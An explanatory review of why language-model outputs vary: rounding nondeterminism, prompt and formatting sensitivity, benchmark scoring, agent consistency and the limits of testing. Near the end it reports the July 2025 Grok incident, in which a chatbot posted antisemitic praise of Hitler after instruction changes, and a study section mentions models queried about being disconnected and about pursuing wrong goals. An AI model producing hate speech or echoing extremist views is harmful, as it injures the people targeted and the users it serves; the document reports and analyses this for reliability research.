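If two outputs have a one in a thousand chance of separating at each token, they are more likely than not to separate within 1,000 tokens and nearly certain to within 10,000. Reasoning models can easily produce 10,000 tokens because they write out long working before they answer.

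Real texts don't meet the assumptions, because close calls come at only some positions. Within a single text, this unevenness makes little difference. If only 10 of the 1,000 positions are close calls, each with a 10% chance of going the other way, the chance of separation is 65% instead of 63%. Differences between prompts matter more. If half of all prompts have a 0.2% chance of separation at each token and the other half never produce a close call, the average chance is still 0.1%, but only 43% of pairs separate within 1,000 tokens, and no more than 50% ever will, however long the outputs are.

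The formula also counts differences in wording that don't change the answer. One solution to an algebra problem may begin "Let x be the number of apples" and another "Call the number of apples x", and both may find that there are twelve. A split changes the answer only if one branch brings in a different fact, method or mistake that the rest of the text doesn't correct.

### Why identical inputs can give different texts

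Even with greedy decoding, two runs of the same prompt can separate because the arithmetic rounds differently.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

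Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which represents numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total of exactly 1. In a 32-bit format, which has much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

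They also show two runs of a model diverging where two words were close in probability. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Since bfloat16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, the two logits were probably one rounding step apart in the first run and tied in the second.

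Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition between runs to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU), which is a common explanation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, disputes it, pointing out that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets the same result down to the last bit.

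According to Thinking Machines, the order of addition changes with the number of requests the server is handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busy. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can do a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up their results. This is faster, but it adds the numbers in a different order. The server would behave identically if it received the same set of requests again, but each user controls only their own.

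To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

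No text made up more than 7.8% of the runs, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. In the formula above, that corresponds to a p of at least 0.25% per token. A few near-ties between tokens would be enough to produce this variety, since seven positions with two likely options each would allow 128 different texts.

### What it costs to repair

Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The new attention routine splits a long sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. It splits a sum over 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method might use four of 250. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

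The repair made the system slower. A single GPU running a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each with the ordinary software. The first repaired version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention routine took 42 seconds, about 61.5% longer than the original. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that building the routines into SGLang, another program for running models on servers, had reduced the slowdown to 34.35%.

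This kind of repeatability holds only with the same hardware, software and number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes tests on a small model, TinyLlama, in two 16-bit formats. Repeated runs in the same format produced identical texts, but the texts often differed between formats. The repair also leaves the model as sensitive as before. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are still nearly tied, so a reworded prompt could still change which one the model picks.

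Yuan and colleagues tried the other obvious remedy, rounding less. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using greedy decoding throughout. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, one of the reasoning models gave solutions that differed across the set-ups for over 90% of the problems in bfloat16, but for only 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

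Its accuracy on those problems hardly changed across the 12 set-ups, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On AIME'24, a harder competition, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was 9.15 points in bfloat16 and zero in the 32-bit format. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual results change, if a model gets some problems right on one machine and different ones right on another.

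The two reasoning models varied more than the two ordinary ones. On AIME'24, the length of their answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens, compared with about 120 to 210 for the ordinary models. Part of this gap arose because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. But Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens were often nearly tied in the reasoning models, which would make their answers diverge more often at any length.

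Doing everything in 32 bits doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and the output text differed on fewer than 3.4% of the problems.

### Long plateaus and rare jumps

These experiments compared finished texts. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to a tiny difference before the software chooses a token. They added very small amounts to the vectors that represent a prompt in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how far the final internal vector moved.

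How the output responded depended on the size of the change to the input. The smallest changes left the output identical to the last bit, because rounding returned every number to its old value. Slightly larger changes survived the first rounding, but rounding errors in the layers then dominated, so the direction of the change hardly mattered. With much larger changes, of around 0.1, the output responded to the change itself, and more strongly in some directions than in others, as calculus would predict.

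When Islam and colleagues increased a change to the input in tiny steps, most steps had no effect on the output, so the median ratio of output change to input change was exactly zero. A few caused sudden jumps, which raised the mean ratio to between about 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the prompts.

Those ratios are less alarming than they look because the steps are so small. A jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of 0.00000000001 is 10 million, but the output has moved by only 0.0001. The largest movements that Islam and colleagues report for whole sweeps are between 0.0001 and 0.015. These prompts were far from a change of token. The logit gap averaged between 0.5 and 1, and in GPT-OSS-20B its lowest value during the sweeps was the same as its average to four decimal places.

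To see what happens near a tie, the researchers altered the vectors for the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. Normally, the leading token would be well ahead. They tested a fine grid of points within 0.00000001 of that position along each axis. The winning token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the grid split into about 800 separate patches. Near a tie, rounding can therefore decide the winner almost arbitrarily. Because the researchers constructed the tie, the 16% does not measure how often an ordinary prompt comes close to one.

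They also found that averaging removes most of the jaggedness. In the model's most sensitive direction, one measurement gave a ratio of over 900. When they added slight noise and averaged 100 measurements, the ratio settled at around 600, close to the 615 that calculus gives. So the function that the model approximates seems fairly smooth at this scale, with small steps from rounding.

The paper also suggests that rounding explains why systems of several cooperating models fail on 23% to 31% of tasks. It doesn't test this, and such systems can fail for many other reasons.

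### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Islam and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic, and the word has a precise meaning in mathematics. Take a system that updates its state step by step, and start it twice from almost the same state. If d₀ is the initial distance between the two copies, the distance after t steps is roughly

d₀ × e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the copies move apart. If λ is 0.3, the distance grows by about 35% per step, and a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic, reaches 0.01 after about 107 steps. If λ is negative, the copies come together.

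Chaos requires more than a positive exponent. The states must also stay within bounds without settling into a repeating cycle. Two different bank balances at the same interest rate move apart exponentially, but they are not chaotic because they grow without limit.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) argue in *Chaos in reason* that language models are chaotic. They slightly altered the vectors of a prompt, let the model generate text, and tracked its internal vectors from token to token. The paths of these vectors moved apart in occasional jumps but stayed within a limited region. They also report that plots of when a path returns close to an earlier state resemble those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

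The jumps are as much a reason to doubt that this is chaos as a sign of it, because chaos is defined by small differences that keep growing. In ordinary generation, if both runs choose the same token, that token goes back in as the next input for both. A small difference remains in the stored results for earlier tokens, but it has no visible effect until two tokens are almost equally likely and the runs choose different ones. The difference then grows to a whole token in a single step.

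Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, favours applying ideas from dynamical systems theory to language models but lists places where they fit badly. The Lyapunov exponent describes behaviour over an unlimited number of steps, but a signal passes through only about 6 to 100 layers. During generation, the state of the system is the whole text so far, which gets longer with every token, so the system can never return to an earlier state.

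Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoids both problems by changing the system. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector and computes the probability of every possible next token. The software then replaces that vector with the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. The usual definition of chaos applies because the input stays the same length and no choice of token discards small differences.

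Each step of this loop multiplies a small difference by three factors: how much the network itself stretches it, the spread among the vectors of the likely next tokens, and 1/T, where T is the temperature. If one token has nearly all the probability, there is almost no spread and differences shrink. They also shrink if T is very high, because 1/T is then small. Jones found chaos in between, where several tokens are likely. He could also move the loop into or out of chaos by adding a fixed vector inside the network. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated a short phrase such as "is it" for ever or wandered without repeating.

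Jones then ran 192 chaotic loops and 192 repeating ones twice each in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing only how the software grouped the requests into batches, which introduced small rounding differences. These differences grew enough to change the text in 173 of the chaotic loops, but they usually died out in the repeating loops, where the text changed in only 7. The two runs of each chaotic loop diverged at about the time its exponent predicted. When the batches were the same, every pair of runs matched to the last bit.

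These runs used 64-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, where the initial rounding errors are far larger, nearly all the loops separated within a step or two, including the repeating ones.

Chatbots don't normally use this continuous feedback when they write, although an experimental method called Soft Thinking uses something similar. Jones compared Soft Thinking with ordinary greedy generation on 256 school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the batches altered 21% of the answers under Soft Thinking and 2.3% under ordinary generation. The continuous feedback may not be the main cause of the difference, because 17.6% of the answers still changed when Jones fed back only the most probable token but kept the rest of the Soft Thinking procedure. The model also did much worse with this procedure, solving at most 30% of the problems, compared with 89% under ordinary generation.

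Three reasoning models that sampled their tokens randomly were less stable, and the same change of batches altered between 10% and 22% of their answers. All 132 altered answers were to problems where at least one run reached its token limit, and none were to the 477 problems where both runs finished in time. But the limits were short, and when Jones raised the reasoning limit for one model, 17% of its answers still changed. He therefore does not claim to know how often answers change when the reasoning runs to completion.

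Jones also tested whether prompts whose loops were chaotic get worse answers in ordinary use. On 4,000 multiplications, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on those prompts, but the gap disappeared once he controlled for problem difficulty.

Jones's loop is therefore chaotic at some settings. Ordinary generation is more like a forking path, where two runs stay together until there is a near-tie between possible next tokens, then separate at once. In practice, we learn more from the number of near-ties and the consequences of each branch than we would from a Lyapunov exponent.

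### Inconsistent mistakes in long reasoning

If long outputs fork more often, a model that makes mistakes on long tasks might make a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias, because its answers are always 3 too high. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

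The researchers measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI system would behave in risky situations. Each model generally attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt also varied between attempts, so the variance on those questions reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to the prompt. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers.

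Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Variance made up most of the error on the questions that took the longest. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent in their mistakes on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but there are several reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

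The researchers acknowledge that long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation, but an attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all but one of them, which would be surprising if length itself were the cause.

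Errors also don't generally become more random just because they accumulate. Suppose a process drifts by 0.1 per step in one direction and also receives a random push of typical size 1. After 10 steps, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 10. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is only 1,000, because the random pushes partly cancel and the drift does not. This example doesn't contradict the measurements, since a multiple-choice answer can't drift without limit, but it shows that a trend found on these tasks may not extend to much longer ones.

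Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

Behaviour can vary while the goal stays fixed. A strong chess player who plays a different opening every day is still trying to win every game. Hägele and colleagues converted answers to the open-ended safety questions into vectors and measured how much the vectors differed. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply almost every time it was asked about being disconnected, but the vector measure can't distinguish a change of intention from a change of argument or wording.

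They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Among all possible systems that evolve step by step, only a vanishingly small fraction consistently pursue one fixed objective. But systems that multiply correctly are also a vanishingly small fraction, and engineers can still build calculators. A model's coherence depends on how strongly training pushes it towards consistency, which they leave out of this argument.

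The study's most serious limitation is in the kind of failure it could detect, because its main tasks had known right answers and the researchers believe the models' training objectives fitted those tasks reasonably well. If developers trained a capable model on the wrong objective, the researchers would expect bias to dominate, since the model would get better at pursuing that objective.

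## How sensitive current models are, and how much is measurement error

Researchers usually measure a language model's sensitivity by running the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, in several formats or wordings and comparing the scores. The most quoted result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only formatting details such as separators, capitals and spacing. The accuracy of open models such as Llama varied by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

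That is the largest gap they found, but later work also found large ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, reviews several of these studies. In one, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best, and its scores varied slightly more between prompts than the seven-billion-parameter version's did. Another study compared 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed which models performed best.

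### One character between examples

Benchmark prompts often begin with a few solved questions, which show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated these examples. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

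| Model | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 39.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 43.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 69.3% | 78.6% |

By choosing the separator, they could put any of the models they ranked in first place.

The gap between the best and worst of 30 results depends heavily on one or two extreme results. GPT-4o had the widest gap, 45.6 points, because its accuracy fell to 33% when a question mark separated the examples. That result accounts for more than half the variance in its scores. The gaps were much smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where they ranged from 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.5 for Gemma-2-9B.

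Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle as smaller ones, but their evidence is mixed. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version had a smaller gap than the 8-billion version on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger gap on a set of common-sense questions (40 points compared with 29).

When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the smaller Llama's average on the common-sense questions rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. This suggests that the models often had difficulty separating one example from the next. In a separate task, which involved looking up a word in a list, Llama's attention to the right entry was about 25% stronger with a line break than with a space.

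### How scoring can exaggerate sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Two common methods are rigid. One searches the model's text for an answer in an expected format. The other, log-likelihood scoring, counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without using a written answer.

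Either method can give a low score to a model that answers correctly. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction should assign "I" nearly all the probability for its first word. Software that compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first word is then comparing four tiny numbers that may have little to do with the option the model would go on to name. With word matching, the answer "Fifty years" to a question from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

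Hua and colleagues tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt changes comes from the scoring method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers first with the usual rigid methods and then with a second language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the model judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

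Two further results support this explanation. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, also fell, from 0.14 to 0.02, when the scoring was changed, so the low sensitivity is not just a result of improvements in newer models. On MATH, where the usual marking software already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, using a model as the judge made little difference.

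The dispute applies to Su and colleagues' figures because they did not use a judge to mark answers. In their set-up, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge and Gemma-2-9B averaged 61%. The same models averaged 83% and 90% in Hua and colleagues' experiments, which used the judge. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But both models could evidently answer many more of the questions than Su and colleagues' figures indicate, and some of the swings between separators may have the same cause.

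Rigid results still matter when another program reads the model's output. If that program accepts only a single letter, a correct answer in the wrong format can cause a failure, though a person reading it on a screen would barely notice the difference. Rigid scoring measures knowledge and formatting together, and whether that is a mistake depends on how people will use the model.

The judge also did less to stabilise comparisons between similar models. Hua and colleagues measured how well two templates agreed on the ranking of the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the four small open models, the judge raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it raised agreement from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the choice of template could still decide which of the four looked best. Agreement on GPQA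 Diamond reached 0.90 when they included the three commercial models, probably because those were far enough ahead to stay on top under any template.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues' data show this because they also had three students mark a sample by hand. For each benchmark, the sample had one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini for the rest.

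For 73% of the questions, the model's answers were either all correct or all wrong across the templates. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues see this consistency as evidence that the template hardly matters. But for 27% of the questions overall, and nearly half of those on GPQA Diamond, the model answered correctly with some templates and wrongly with others.

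A question falls in this group if even one of the 12 templates gives a different result from the rest, so two templates picked at random would give different results much less often. Twelve templates form 66 pairs. If one template differs from the other 11, then 11 pairs differ, and if the templates split six against six, 36 do. The model would therefore be right with one random template and wrong with another on between 4.5% and 15% of the questions. This doesn't count cases where the model switched from one wrong answer to another. Hua and colleagues don't report asking the same question twice with the same template, so some of the differences may also come from rounding differences between runs.

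Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 questions, about as many as the ARC-Challenge test set, and changing the prompt template changes the result on 4% of them, or 48 questions. If all 48 went from right to wrong, the score would fall by 4 points. If each is equally likely to go either way, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the two scores typically differ by about √48, or 7 questions, which is 0.6 of a point. The standard deviation of scores across many templates would then be about 0.4 of a point, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2. We should therefore expect the average score to stay steady even if dozens of individual results change.

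Sadrieh measured how much of the variation between prompt templates is hidden by averaging scores over questions. If template A gets one question right and another wrong, and template B does the opposite, both score 50%, even though the result on each question depended entirely on the template. Sadrieh calculated the gap between the best and worst templates for each question, then compared the average of those gaps with the gap between the templates' overall scores. Across four small open models and 11 datasets, on average 54% of the per-question gap came from different templates being best for different questions. The share ranged from about 15% on one dataset to more than 70% on several others.

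Choosing a better template therefore can't remove most of this variation. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) gives an example from a system that labels table columns. For a column containing the entry "on-schedule", the system chose "Status Type" when the instruction was "Select the option which best describes the input", but "Date" when it was "Pick the column's label" in a slightly different layout. An error like this may hardly affect overall accuracy, but it matters to anyone who relies on that column.

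### Frontier models in medicine

All of this assumes that the reworded questions mean the same as the originals. If they don't, a different answer may be correct, and the experiment will overstate the model's sensitivity. Researchers often check by converting both versions into vectors and measuring how similar the vectors are. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) points out that this method can score "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as highly similar. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues instead kept a reworded question only if each version logically implied the other, then had a language model and a clinical expert check the results. Among the 16 open models they tested, those with extra medical training were not reliably more stable than general ones.

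The examples in *PSF-Med* (2026) show why sensitivity is hard to separate from measurement error. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model that reads images, answered "yes" when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax and "no" when asked about evidence of a collapsed lung. In another case it answered "no" to a question about atelectasis and "yes" to one about lung collapse. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and atelectasis is a loss of air from the lung tissue. Doctors describe both as a collapsed lung, so the reworded questions are more ambiguous than the originals. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for other examples. The model answered "no" when asked whether the lung was hyperinflated and "yes" when asked whether the X-ray showed signs of hyperinflation.

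Such cases also seem rare. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that only 0.16% of question pairs in the standard test set produced opposite answers. The researchers had to build a special collection of 158 cases to have enough to study.

The best evidence on leading commercial models comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical decisions that involve a choice between values. The researchers reworded the phrase describing a value, with changes ranging from light to heavy, and kept the rest of the case the same. They also reran the original wording to see how often a decision changed without any rewording.

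With identical wording, 3% of decisions differed from the model's usual one. When phrases were reworded, the average share that differed stayed below 9% at every level of rewording, and the difference from 3% was not statistically significant. Far more decisions changed when the researchers reversed the ethical meaning of a phrase, so the models' stability under rewording was not simply a result of ignoring the phrase.

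The repeat runs make this study more informative than most. It did not find a difference, but its results do not rule out that rewording changes a few decisions in every hundred.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) phrased the same prompt in four clinical styles and also found that leading models answered consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.95, while MedGemma scored 0.67. So on short questions with a limited set of answers, the best recent models appear to be much less sensitive than the small open models that produced many of the best-known results.

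### Agents that carry out tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to complete a task over many steps. Because there are many steps, small differences can grow, as they do in long texts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings and issue refunds.

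Each agent attempted each task five times with identical instructions. If p is the share of those attempts that succeed, the agent's consistency on the task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It drops quickly in between. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04.

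Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Since the instructions were the same each time, these differences came mainly from rounding and similar effects, not from sensitivity to the prompt. The reasoning models may also have varied through random sampling, because the researchers couldn't set their temperature to zero.

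They also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between attempts. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it gives a perfect score to a weak model that fails a task every time and a score near zero to a stronger one that solves it three times out of five. Low consistency can therefore be a sign that a model has begun to solve tasks it previously could not.

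Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then dividing the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. Models differed substantially on this measure, and the latest ones were generally only a little better. Most models handled technical problems well, such as a tool that returned an error or a database that listed its fields in a new order, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble.

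Because this measure compares two averages, changes in opposite directions cancel out. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1. The researchers also cap the ratio at 1, even when an agent does better on the paraphrases. The measure could therefore considerably understate how many outcomes change.

Over the two years of model releases that the study covers, models became noticeably better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, and they broke the rules of the customer service task less often. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

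The study covers only a small sample of what agents do. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. They also tested only one way of connecting each benchmark's tools to the models, and another might have given different results. Finally, they measured consistency over only five attempts at each task. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should have a consistency of 0, but with five attempts it would score 0.2 on average, because by luck it would often succeed or fail at least four times.

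### Training models to be less sensitive

An obvious remedy is to train a model on many phrasings of each instruction. Su and colleagues tried a version of this by varying the separators while training a small Llama model, but it remained as sensitive as before. They suspect this was because the training data lacked the kind of solved examples that appeared in the test. Meng and colleagues trained models on several templates for a single task, labelling table columns, and performance improved and became stable across templates.

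Sadrieh tried a more general approach, training models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Each training step calculates how to change every weight in the network to make the right answer more likely, and these changes differ between phrasings of the same question. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings required changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the changes, which cancelled out about a fifth of their size.

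Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, is designed to avoid this cancellation. For each phrasing, it drops the smallest 20% of the weight changes. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining increases or decreases have the larger total, and averages only those. On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, this roughly halved the variation between phrasings of the same question, counting only questions the model could answer under at least one phrasing. It also gave the smaller model the highest accuracy of any method, but it lowered the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model.

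The technique didn't help the two models with eight billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which takes less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and suspects that this prevented the technique from working. The larger models were already more stable. Their best results varied less than half as much as the best results from the small models, so model size mattered more than the training method.

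More consistent answers were not always better. Sadrieh examined six questions on which ordinary training had left the smaller Llama especially unstable. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Another method in the comparison penalised the model directly for giving different answers to different phrasings. It worked well on one of the larger models but was unreliable on the others, and Sadrieh found that gains in consistency on familiar tasks often didn't transfer to new ones. Together with Meng and colleagues' result, this suggests that developers can make a model stable on a task they know in advance, but have less control over how it responds to rewording on other tasks.

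Scoring complicates this evidence too, and neither Rouge-L nor log-likelihood scoring replaces checking the answers themselves. Sadrieh mainly used Rouge-L, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, so it can penalise a correct answer that uses different words. Under log-likelihood scoring, the gaps between the best and worst templates shrank, and Sadrieh argues that this method hides sensitivity in what a model writes. Hua and colleagues had found that the same kind of scoring exaggerated sensitivity. Both can be right. A fine-tuned model may still rank the right option highest while its written answers vary, and a prompt that asks for a full sentence can lower that option's rank while the written answers stay correct.

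### The Grok incident

In July 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X published antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler. Its developer, xAI, apologised a few days later and said it believed an update to the software around the model had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, and the language model itself hadn't changed.

xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and identified a few lines as responsible. These were instructions for Grok to be frank and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values, and to reinforce whatever views were already in the conversation, including hate speech. xAI didn't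 say in its statement how much each line contributed.

The few lines of text that changed how the chatbot behaved in front of a very large audience were instructions to behave differently, and a human employee who received them would also have written differently. This makes the case different from extreme sensitivity to changes that preserve meaning, such as an extra space or a synonym. In Jacobsen and colleagues' terms, the change was semantic, so a model that carried on exactly as before would have been too insensitive.

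The failure was that the bot's behaviour changed too much. Someone who asks for a frank reply that matches the tone of a conversation probably expects blunter language, and doesn't expect the bot to adopt the views of an extremist it is replying to. The instructions were also part of the prompt used for the bot's replies in general, so one edit could affect many conversations at once.

The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often harmless rewording changes a model's answers, and the tests described above might not have caught the problem. Engineers could have paraphrased the instructions in a dozen ways and found Grok's behaviour consistent, because every version would still have included the instruction to match the tone of the post. To find the problem before release, they would have had to try the new instructions on hostile conversations and read the replies.

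## Why exhaustive testing is impossible and sampling falls short

Engineers at xAI could not have tried the new Grok instructions on every possible conversation before release. The case against relying on tests has four premises: there are too many possible inputs, passing a test is weak evidence about similar inputs, serious failures can be too rare to turn up in a sample, and real use differs from testing. Each premise is open to a reasonable objection, and some need weakening as a result.

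### The number of possible prompts

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 (10⁵) tokens. There are then (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph. A billion computers each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no customer would type, but excluding them still leaves too many to test. If only two tokens could sensibly continue the text at each position, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ prompts, or about 10³⁰, and testing them at a million a second would take around 40 million billion years. Real conversations can also run to thousands of tokens, and testers can't safely ignore the gibberish, because an attacker can send it.

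A more serious objection is that people test ordinary software and rely on it every day, even though it also has far too many possible inputs to test them all. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values. The device has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, and most budgets allow a few hundred tests. Testing is still worthwhile because failures seldom depend on many settings at once. For example, a microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes has a fault that depends on two settings.

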